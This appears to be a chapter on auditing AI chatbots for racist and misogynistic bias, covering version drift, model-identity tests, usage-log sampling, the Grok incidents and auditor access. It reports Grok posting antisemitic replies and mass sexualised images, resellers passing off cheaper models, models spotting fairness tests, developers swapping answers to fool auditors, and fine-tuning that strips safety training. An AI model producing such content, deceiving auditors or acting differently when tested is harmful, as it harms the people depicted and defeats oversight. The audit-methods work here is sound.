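*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test used 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June, though a change this small may be partly chance. A claim made in March that GPT-4 was too willing to answer such questions would have been out of date by June.

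GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion poll questions in June than in March, falling from 97.6% of 1,506 questions to 22.1%. A test like the Anti-Defamation League's, in which models rated how far they agreed with statements about Jews, could have gone from thousands of usable answers to mostly refusals in those three months. That might look like a large fall in prejudice, even if the remaining answers were as prejudiced as before.

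The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered almost every poll question, but 27% of the answers changed between versions. To find out how much of this was ordinary variation, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice at a temperature of 0.1. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs, and the June version changed 7.0%. Most of the 27% must therefore have come from a difference between the versions.

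Some of the largest changes were superficial. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked when pasted into a testing website fell from 52% to 10% because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. When researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it began to capitalise the first letter. An auditor whose program counted only "[yes]" as an invitation to interview could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 no longer invited anyone.

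The study is good evidence that two versions of a product can behave very differently, but it doesn't show that a version can change while keeping the same dated name. Developers could request the March and June versions separately, but someone who used only the undated name "gpt-4" would have moved from one to the other without changing their code. Outsiders can no longer make the comparison because OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for 23 October.

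### A thirteen-month audit of startup funding

Facchini asked the harder question of whether an audit result still holds when the model's identifier stays the same. The prompt told a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, described a startup with an AI tool for learning languages, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder changed, across two sexes, six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma) with three names for each sex, and six universities. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented elite education, while Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represented non-elite education.

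This gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, six models judged the founders again, using this pitch and five others. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

By the second round, most of the original models had gone:

| Model in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite advantage in 2025 (d) | Successor | Elite advantage in September 2026 (d) |
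|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Still available | 0.47 | gpt-5.6-sol | 0.34 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Retired on 1 June 2026 | 0.42 | gemini-3.7-flash | 0.41 |
| mistral-large-2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 0.23 | mistral-large-2512 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn from the host's shared service on 14 May 2026 | 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 is open-weight, so someone with enough hardware could still run it. The two retired models could no longer be tested. Facchini could retest only GPT-4.1 under the same dated identifier, and its answers had changed.

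The d in the table is Cohen's d, which expresses a gap in terms of how much the amounts vary:

d = (average amount for one group − average amount for the other) / standard deviation of the amounts.

In 2025, GPT-4.1's average investment was €121,000, and it was about €11,000 higher for French names than for White American ones. With a standard deviation of about €36,000, that is an effect size of d = 0.30. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. A year later this advantage was zero. The advantage for elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities had also become smaller. The advantage for women had grown slightly, from 0.18 to 0.22.

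The disappearance of the French advantage is far too large to be chance if each of the 10,800 answers counts as a separate observation, but there were only six French names and six White American ones. When Facchini grouped the answers by name, chance alone would produce a change this large about 1.5% of the time, or about 13% after correcting for testing nine effects. None of the nine changes was statistically significant after that correction.

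A joint test of whether the nine effects changed as a set gave stronger evidence. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur about 0.5% of the time, even with the answers grouped by name. Tests of this kind can exaggerate the evidence with only 36 names. Still, the October run supports the result, because GPT-4.1's French advantage moved by only 0.07 in five weeks, compared with 0.30 in the previous year. GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences therefore probably changed, but it is much less certain that the French advantage in particular disappeared.

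The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced the model itself. The prompts were identical to the last character, which rules out a change in wording. However, the 2025 program didn't save the model name that the API returned, so we are relying on the program's code for the claim that GPT-4.1 gave the first set of answers.

Claude Fable 5.1 provides better evidence that an individual effect can change while the model's identifier stays the same. The advantage it gave elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the API reported the same model both times. The change remained significant after grouping by name and correcting for nine effects. But Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so nobody knows whether a shift of this size is normal for Claude. The advantage GPT-5.6 Sol gave elite founders rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the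 first and second halves of a single run.

### Why the pattern lasted longer than the numbers

The study's main effect concerns elite education, not race or sex. Founders from elite universities did better in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch, by 0.17 to 0.88. Women also did better than men in every run. Across the six pitches and six models tested in October, the elite advantage was positive in 35 of 36 combinations and statistically significant in 33.

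Facchini attributes this persistence to the models' similar training. Investors have often rewarded elite degrees, companies train their models on text that reflects this, and a new model learns the same preference. The size of that preference depends on details that differ between models, such as the exact data, the later training and the filters. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary any model's training data. Another possible explanation is that the prompt contains almost no information about the founder except a name and a university, so any model that favors one founder will probably do so based on the university.

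A newer model can also show the same preference in a different way. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor gave funded elite founders only about €9,000 more, which an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported as a large improvement. But the gap in funding rates had grown to 33 points.

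Depending on the unit, accurate figures can show that a model's bias grew or shrank between versions. Mistral's gap between elite and other founders fell from about €24,000 to about €20,000, yet its d more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. This happened because d divides the gap by the standard deviation, and the newer model's amounts varied much less.

None of this shows that racial bias is equally persistent. The effects of origin were smaller and less stable than the effect of education. In 13 of the 16 runs, removing a single name reversed the direction of at least one origin effect, though only where the effect was already weak. GPT-4o had generated the names, and nobody checked whether people would associate them with the intended origins. An old audit that found a model favouring White applicants is a good reason to test the model's successor, but it doesn't show whether the successor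 has the same bias.

### Is it still the same model?

Repeating a full bias audit every week would be expensive. A cheaper option is to check regularly whether an API still gives the same kind of answers, and repeat the audit when it doesn't. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this. The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted reference, about ten times each, and measures how similar the answers are. Two answers are similar if they have the same character in many of the same positions. The auditor then calculates

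distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance will be close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them into two random sets and recalculate the distance. If very few of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

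In trials, the test typically detected a modified model 77% of the time. The modifications included compressing the weights to save money and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision. It almost always detected when one model had replaced another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of the swaps.

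The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one model differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the paper discloses this and the code is public.

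A closed model has no published weights to serve as the reference, so an auditor has to use answers saved from an earlier date, which can't be collected after the change has happened. A positive result doesn't show what changed or whether it affects anyone's treatment. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on resellers of AI models, warns that a negative result is easy to overrate. Such a result covers only the prompts in the sample. If those were all fragments of Wikipedia articles about banks, the test would miss a new filter that reacts to the word "Muslim".

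A newer method identifies a model by its mistakes. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask a model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions it repeatedly answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. Other models are unlikely to make all the same errors. The auditor puts these questions to the official model again, to measure how often its answers change, and then to the suspect service. If the service's answers differ from the saved ones significantly more often, it is probably running something other than the official model.

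For example, Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted its earlier answers on 4.3% of 681 questions, while one reseller's supposed Opus 4.6 contradicted them on 47.9%. In controlled tests, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price range or a lower one, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. Those 16 checks are too few to prove that false alarms are rare, though another 28 on newer models also produced none. KBF flagged seven of the 28 services tested on six resale platforms, and six of those seven were sold as Claude models. An auditor who uses a reseller may therefore publish a finding about Claude that is really about a cheaper model.

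KBF is designed to ignore changes in temperature and system prompt, so that it doesn't flag honest resellers. In 30 checks of genuine models under varied settings, it raised no alarms, while the method from *Model Equality Testing* raised 29. Those 29 are errors when the goal is to catch dishonest resellers, but some of them would be useful warnings to someone auditing a chatbot for sexism. A new system prompt can change how the chatbot writes about women even if the model is the same, and KBF could miss that change.

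The safest approach is to run an identity test and repeat a small part of the original audit, perhaps a few hundred of the references for Maria and Mark. If either result changes, or the company announces a new version, the auditor should repeat the whole audit.

### What an auditor should keep

All these checks depend on what the auditor saved the first time.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
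| Date and time of every request | Others can compare the result with announced changes and shutdowns |
| Identifier requested, identifier returned and the service used | An undated name, a redirect or a reseller may have supplied a different model |
| Settings, including temperature, maximum length and any system prompt | Different settings can produce different answers from the same model |
| Full text of every prompt, exactly as sent | A template doesn't show which names and wording the model received |
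| Every answer, including refusals and errors | Others can recount them and look for selective reporting |

Facchini's study shows how easily gaps in these records cause trouble. The model name from 2025 was missing, and the project's files contained a second version of the prompt, which limited the investment to between €10,000 and €1 million. A critic could have argued that switching prompts explained the change in GPT-4.1. Because the program had saved every prompt as sent, Facchini could show that nobody had used the second version.

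Failed answers also need to be kept in full. In the October tests, 162 of Claude's answers did not follow the required format, and this happened more than twice as often for founders with minority names as for others (0.73% versus 0.27%). Discarding these answers would have distorted the comparison between groups. Facchini could recover the decisions only because the full answers were on file.

A model's complete replies remain useful after it is retired. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and both models' replies, so anyone can still check how they classified the sensitive questions, or rescore the replies if a classifier changes, as Perspective did. But nobody can ask a retired model new questions, so it is worth collecting more replies than the first analysis needs.

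## How often does it happen in real use?

Even a perfectly documented audit covers only a model's answers to the auditor's own prompts. Finding out how often ordinary users get racist or misogynistic answers requires counting them in a sample of real conversations. Normally only the company can do this, because it has the usage logs. OpenAI has published several such counts. Outsiders have made their own when a chatbot answered in public, as xAI's Grok does, and they can also study conversations that users have donated.

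### How large a sample?

A sample can be a tiny fraction of all conversations, as long as each conversation had the same chance of selection. If a share p of n randomly chosen answers are bad, the 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

Suppose an auditor finds 100 sexist answers in a random sample of 20,000. The rate is 0.5% and the margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 0.6%. The formula for the margin doesn't include the total number of conversations, so a sample of this size gives as precise an estimate for a service with a billion conversations as for one with a million.

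Measuring the rate of rare answers takes a much larger sample. If 1 in 10,000 answers is bad, a random sample of 20,000 answers would contain two bad ones on average, and none at all about 14% of the time. To measure that rate to within 10%, the auditor would need nearly four million answers. The effort could still be worthwhile, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 bad answers a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. But nobody can read four million answers, so a program would have to judge most of them.

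### What OpenAI found when it changed users' names

ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and people often give their names when they ask for help with an email. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined whether a user's name affects ChatGPT's answers. The researchers compared its answers to the same request from users with different names, such as John and Amanda. This is a paired-prompt test, but it used millions of requests from real users, which no outside auditor could have collected.

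To protect privacy, the researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, read the private chats and report only general patterns. GPT-4o compared the two answers and judged whether the difference between them reflected a harmful stereotype. The researchers didn't tell it which answer was for which name, so it couldn't attribute the simpler one to Amanda by default.

GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some subjects on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, while newer models stayed below 1% on every type of task. Story-writing requests produced stereotypes more often than any other prompt tested. Accuracy did not depend on the user's name. Some differences were not clearly harmful. For example, users with female-sounding names got more stories with female heroes, which some of them may have liked.

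OpenAI also says that less than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. This figure has a different denominator from the 0.1% because it leaves out cases in which the name made no difference. Neither figure covers insults that ChatGPT would give to everyone, or people who reveal their race or sex in some other way, such as by mentioning a mosque or a pregnancy. The study mainly covered English conversations, common American names and four racial and ethnic groups.

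Outsiders can repeat part of the work, because OpenAI published the instructions it used to tell ChatGPT a user's name. They can't see the private requests or how GPT-4o rated them. Human raters checked GPT-4o only on public chats, and agreed with it more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race. GPT-4o found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. ChatGPT may have produced fewer of them, or GPT-4o may have missed more of them, and the published figures don't show which.

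Even 90% agreement is low for measuring something that happens once in a thousand cases, because false alarms alone could produce a rate that high. Hiding the names should help, because false alarms would then suggest bias against John about as often as bias against Amanda, and researchers can subtract one from the other. But hiding the names doesn't help with the stereotypes that GPT-4o misses.

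OpenAI still uses a version of this test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it now consists of more than 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. Dividing by ten may have been about right for GPT-4o-mini, because the prompts were chosen for its failures. But a newer model might fail on different prompts, and the estimate would then be wrong. The current test also compares only male and female names, so it can't detect racial stereotypes.

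### Very small rates from very large logs

A later OpenAI study, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), gives an even smaller figure. It estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. Some of its test questions concerned immigration and women's roles, so the subject overlaps with racism and misogyny.

OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because users seldom ask politically slanted questions. If, for example, one question in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 2% of the answers to political questions are biased. The post doesn't give the sample size. Even if none of the sampled answers were biased, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 of them to support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%.

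OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes how the company now also tries to predict such rates before it releases a model. The company takes past conversations, has the new model write its own last answer, and counts how many of the new answers break the rules. The researchers tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at data from real use, so they couldn't adjust them to fit.

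Another advantage is that the prompts come from real people. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually recognised a fairness test when given the same application under four names.

OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model in July 2026, would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI also reported that the model gave disallowed answers to 1.8% of a set of difficult prompts about hate and harassment, roughly 200 times the predicted rate. The two categories don't match exactly, but most of the gap presumably comes from the difficulty of the prompts.

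The prediction has several weaknesses as evidence about racism or misogyny. OpenAI's harassment policy also covers abuse unrelated to race or sex, and the published rate doesn't separate racist or misogynistic abuse from the rest. The sample left out conversations with images. It also left out users who didn't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and they may well discuss more sensitive subjects. OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its predictions for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method after the previous release. Outsiders can't check them either, because they have neither the conversations nor the real rates.

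None of this suggests that OpenAI invented its figures. It published results for the worst tasks and models along with the averages, and it described many of the limitations itself. But the company chose the definition, the sample and the grader, and readers have to trust it on all three even though it would benefit from a low result.

### Grok, a chatbot that answers in public

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user mentions its account. Outsiders can collect these replies and the requests that prompted them without xAI's help, and calculate how often the replies are racist or misogynistic.

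In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, some of which praised Hitler. xAI removed posts and later apologised. It said an update to the code around the model had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users for about 16 hours. Sixteen hours is about 2% of a month, so an average for the whole of July would have made the episode look minor. Anyone who started collecting replies after the deletions would also have undercounted the offensive ones. Even a complete collection could only have shown whether the timing fitted xAI's explanation. Testing the cause would have required running Grok with and without the update.

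The next episode lasted longer, and the counts are much better. From late December 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok to alter pictures that people had posted of themselves, often to remove their clothes. Several groups tried to measure how many sexualised images resulted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the resulting estimate of 3,002,712 for the whole period. That number looks far too exact, since sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 30,000 either way, though this hardly matters for a total of three million.

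The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which is the 0.5% from the example above, with the same margin of 0.1 points. The Center estimated more than 23,000 such images in total, but sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more, because the Center used AI to help sort the images. A program that mistook one in 500 of the other images for a sexualised picture of a child would add about 40 false cases to the sample, so people need to check every image it flags.

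The New York Times (2026) analysed a much larger set, 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out images of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection. The newspaper estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the foundation-funded research group AI Forensics, covers an earlier week. It reports that 53% of about 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

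| Count | Images or period examined | What counted | Result | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| The New York Times | 525,000, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | No total |
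| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

The estimates differ less than they seem to. heise online's *Analyses* notes that the newspaper's 1.8 million is a conservative reading and covers only women, while the Center also counted men and children. Grok made more than four million images in the period, so the newspaper's minimum is roughly 40% of them. Bouchaud's figures imply about 43% for women in minimal clothing. These groups used different samples, dates and definitions, so their agreement is good evidence that the share was very large. No reasonable definition of "sexualised" would reduce the total to a handful, even if people disagreed about particular bikini pictures.

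According to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger to Google's Gemini model. This figure is not comparable to the Center's 0.5%, which counts only sexualised images of children. The 2% is not limited to sexualised images, and it includes people who looked exactly 18.

The Center also did not assess whether the people in the pictures had agreed to the changes, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have altered their own photographs or asked for pictures of invented people. The total of three million sexualised images therefore can't be read as a count of victims.

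AFP asked xAI about the findings and received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies." The reply contained no competing figure, although xAI could have produced one more easily than anyone because it could have counted every image and refusal.

These percentages are shares of the images Grok produced, so they leave out the requests it refused. If users made 1,000 requests for sexualised pictures and Grok refused 900, the remaining 100 could still be most of the images it made that hour. To measure how often Grok complied, an auditor would have to count all the requests, including the refused ones. Bouchaud's collection of 50,000 messages that mentioned Grok could be a starting point.

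The same caution applies to the claim that Grok was misogynistic. Women were the large majority of those pictured, which shows that people mainly used Grok to sexualise women. It doesn't show that Grok treated women differently from men, because users may have made more requests about women. An auditor could test this by comparing how often Grok refused similar requests about women and about men. Even without that comparison, the counts are strong evidence for critics' accusation that xAI gave people a tool for humiliating women.

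AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The group took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. But Grok could still produce far more explicit images on its own website and app, where outsiders could try requests but couldn't sample what other users made. If some users moved from X to the app, the public count would have exaggerated the improvement.

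X is also an unusual place to talk to a chatbot because people there write for an audience, and one successful provocation encourages others to try the same thing. Although the rate of racist replies on X fairly measures Grok's behavior there, it would be a poor guide to what Grok tells someone who asks privately for help with a job application.

### Conversations that users donate

Private conversations can also become public if users agree to share them. The best source of this kind is WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face if they agreed to have their chats published without identifying details.

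The answers in WildChat come from old models, but an auditor can send its prompts to a current model and count the racist or misogynistic answers. She can also use the prompts to estimate how common each kind of request is, for example by counting how many people asked for a job reference.

WildChat's users may not be typical. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, could check this because they had access to OpenAI's private data. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5 Thinking then graded these answers for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, including hate and harassment. The researchers compared the results with rates from at least roughly 200,000 real conversations per model.

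For three of the models, the rates from WildChat were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. If WildChat suggests that 10 answers in 100,000 are hateful, the true number is likely to be around 3 to 30. For the range to hold for about 95% of predictions, an auditor would have to allow for a factor of 11 in either direction. The estimates are accurate enough to show that a problem is common or very rare, but they wouldn't settle an argument between a critic who says 0.02% and a company that says 0.01%.

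Even this result is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. The method worked much worse for behaviour that mostly occurs when a model does long tasks with tools, such as lying about whether it used a tool. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

People who wanted to discuss an abusive marriage or an illness are probably missing too, because they had a good reason not to use a service that publishes its chats. The page was on a site for AI developers, so it presumably attracted more programmers and fewer pensioners than ChatGPT does. It also lacked the names and other details that users had saved in ChatGPT, which might lead a model to stereotype them. But a free service may have attracted people who wanted to provoke offensive answers. The first three problems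 could make the measured rate of racist answers too low, and the last could make it too high.

Sheahan and Carroll's check is also hard to extend to other companies. They had real rates only for OpenAI's models, and nobody outside Google knows whether WildChat would predict Gemini's behaviour equally well. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any kind of misalignment. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's. But the rankings covered bad behaviour in general, so racism may have had very little effect on them. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have rated other OpenAI models too favourably.

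OpenAI's comparison used the complete system that ChatGPT's users get, including its safety filters. Outsiders repeating the exercise would normally have to use the API, so their error could be larger than a factor of three, and only the company could tell them by how much.

### Could companies release their logs?

Companies have a serious reason not to publish their users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and most never agreed to let strangers read what they wrote. Removing names and addresses isn't always enough, because a rare illness and the name of a small employer may together identify someone. Conversations also contain other people's private information. A manager who asks for help with an employee's reference can agree to donate the chat, but the employee hasn't consented.

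A copyright case in New York shows that there are options between publication and secrecy. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and did not include conversations from business, education or API customers.

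OpenAI objected that this would violate its users' privacy. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that a spokesperson, citing the company's security chief, said it would disregard longstanding privacy standards. But in November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations, pointing to existing court orders and to OpenAI's own "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs, according to Law360. In December, she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had presented no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

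District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in early January 2026. According to National Law Review, these protections had satisfied her: the publishers would get 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict how the lawyers could use the material.

The dispute closely resembles the arguments about racist answers. OpenAI had accused The New York Times of manipulating its evidence, much as Google accused Common Sense Media of using contrived searches. Wang considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's accusation. Ordinary users' conversations can show what ChatGPT does when no litigant chooses the prompts.

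OpenAI had also offered to search the logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers, but the judges rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A search like this would be nearly useless for measuring a rate, because an auditor who received only the conversations that OpenAI's search had flagged as racist wouldn't know the total number of conversations or how many racist ones the search had missed.

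A random sample of 20 million conversations is enough to measure even rare behaviour. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a racist answer, the sample would include about 2,000 of them, enough to estimate the rate with a margin of error of about 4% of its value. If the rate were one in a million, the sample would include about 20, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely but enough to show that the problem exists, provided the auditor could find them.

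Researchers who study racism can't use these conversations, because the court ordered their disclosure only for the copyright case. The newest ones date from November 2024, and OpenAI has since retired some of the models it offered then. The case shows that a company can prepare and share a large random sample under legal protection, though the protection may be imperfect and users may be uncomfortable with the arrangement.

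Removing identifying details also makes discrimination harder to study, because names are among the clearest signs of a person's race and sex. If the company replaces both "Maria" and "Mark" with "[name]", an auditor can still find insults but can't tell whether the model wrote them different references. The company could keep some of this information by replacing each name with another that suggests the same sex and background, but it would have to guess both.

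An auditor may not need to read the conversations. In OpenAI's study of names, GPT-4o read the private chats and reported only the overall patterns. An auditor could define a racist answer, choose the grader and have OpenAI run it on a random sample, so that only the counts left the company. This would protect users much better than sending millions of chats to a law firm. The auditor would still have to trust that the sample was random and that OpenAI had run the grader as agreed.

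## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor would depend less on a company's honesty if she could examine the model herself, but companies rarely allow this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the known outside audits of leading models up to January 2024 involved only black-box access and limited documentation. Whether that is enough depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor can measure a gap in how the model treats men and women by sending enough prompts, but she may have to look inside the model to learn whether the company gave her the model's real answers.

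### What each kind of access could add

Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because nobody can try every prompt, so the model may fail on prompts the auditor didn't think of. A company that knows the auditor's prompts can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Such an audit could be worse than none, because it might lead the public to trust the model too much.

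Access to the weights would help most in finding rare failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a slur, and a program can use these calculations to raise that chance step by step. This could find a racist answer that a million ordinary prompts would miss. However, the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a company could fairly reply that no user would type them. Outsiders can do some of this work without access to a closed model's weights, since researchers have developed such prompts on open-weight models and used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

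Activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes a prompt, could show whether it has inferred a person's race or sex. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no program could predict from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence of equal treatment than any number of sample conversations. The same test would work for religion or race, but most models would probably fail it, since Gaebler and colleagues found that models could infer applicants' race and sex even without names. Failing would not prove unequal treatment, because a model may infer someone's race without using it in its response.

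Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor could do the same with a few abusive texts to see whether training had only suppressed a polite chatbot's racism. The result matters if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone might steal it. It is weak evidence about the answers that ordinary users get, and the auditor would need to show that the new examples had not taught the model the abuse.

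Training data and company records would help an auditor explain a bias. Audits of widely used public datasets have found hateful and sexual material that their makers had overlooked, and records of who rated a model's answers could point to particular prejudices. Internal test results would show what the company already knew, so the auditor could concentrate on what the company hadn't tested. Google defended LaMDA by citing 11 ethics reviews, which an auditor with access to company records could have read.

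There is also a good case for black-box audits. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, point out that such audits are cheap to repeat, expose no proprietary code and still work after the company changes its technology. Auditors could not design a new procedure for every company's training process. Cen and Alur also write that the results are guaranteed to match how the AI would behave in practice, but that is true only if the company sends the auditor's prompts to the same system that everyone else uses. Cen later helped test what an auditor can do if the company sends the prompts to a different system.

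### More queries or a look inside?

Goyal, Cen and colleagues varied three things an auditor might ask for. The first was access, from the model's answers alone to the activations in each of its layers. The second was the number of queries or example conversations. The third was computing power, measured by the size of the probe, a small neural network the auditor uses for analysis. They trained probes for three tasks and compared the results.

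| Task | Models tested | Effect of more data | Effect of more computing power | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 4 to 10 percentage points with larger probes | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Error falls by 1 to 3 points |
| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Helps only if the auditor sees more than the answers | Little | Detection score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
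| Detect lies | Four language models | Score rises by 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 | First visible layer adds 0.13 |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. A larger sample makes both averages more precise, but seeing the activations would not make a small sample more representative.

For the second task, the researchers imagined a developer who is asked about one applicant but reports the model's answer about a similar applicant, who had received the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The detection score is the chance that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a random swapped answer than to a random honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, however many queries they had. Access to the model's confidence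 added 0.08 to the detection score, access to the layer nearest the answer added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the question added 0.05.

Catching swapped answers therefore required internal access, but even with it, detection was unreliable. At 0.69, a probe would often flag honest companies or miss dishonest ones. The imaginary developer also handed over real activations from the wrong applicant. A more determined developer might invent activations, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder but did not test.

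The main limitation is that the first two tasks did not involve language models. Each classifier took five numbers about a person, passed them through 56 artificial neurons and returned a yes or no. A chatbot has billions of weights and writes whole pages. The researchers also trained the probes on more than a thousand similar classifiers whose gaps or swapped answers they already knew, and no auditor has a thousand versions of Gemini to train probes on. The general point about averages should still hold for chatbots, but the exact trade-offs between queries and access may not.

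The third task did use language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, and internal access helped again. With access to one layer, training on 100 example conversations gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than training on 3,000 without that access. But the best-equipped probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when they were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. A probe trained to recognise sexism in job references might fail in the same way on medical notes.

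### How to pass an audit without being fair

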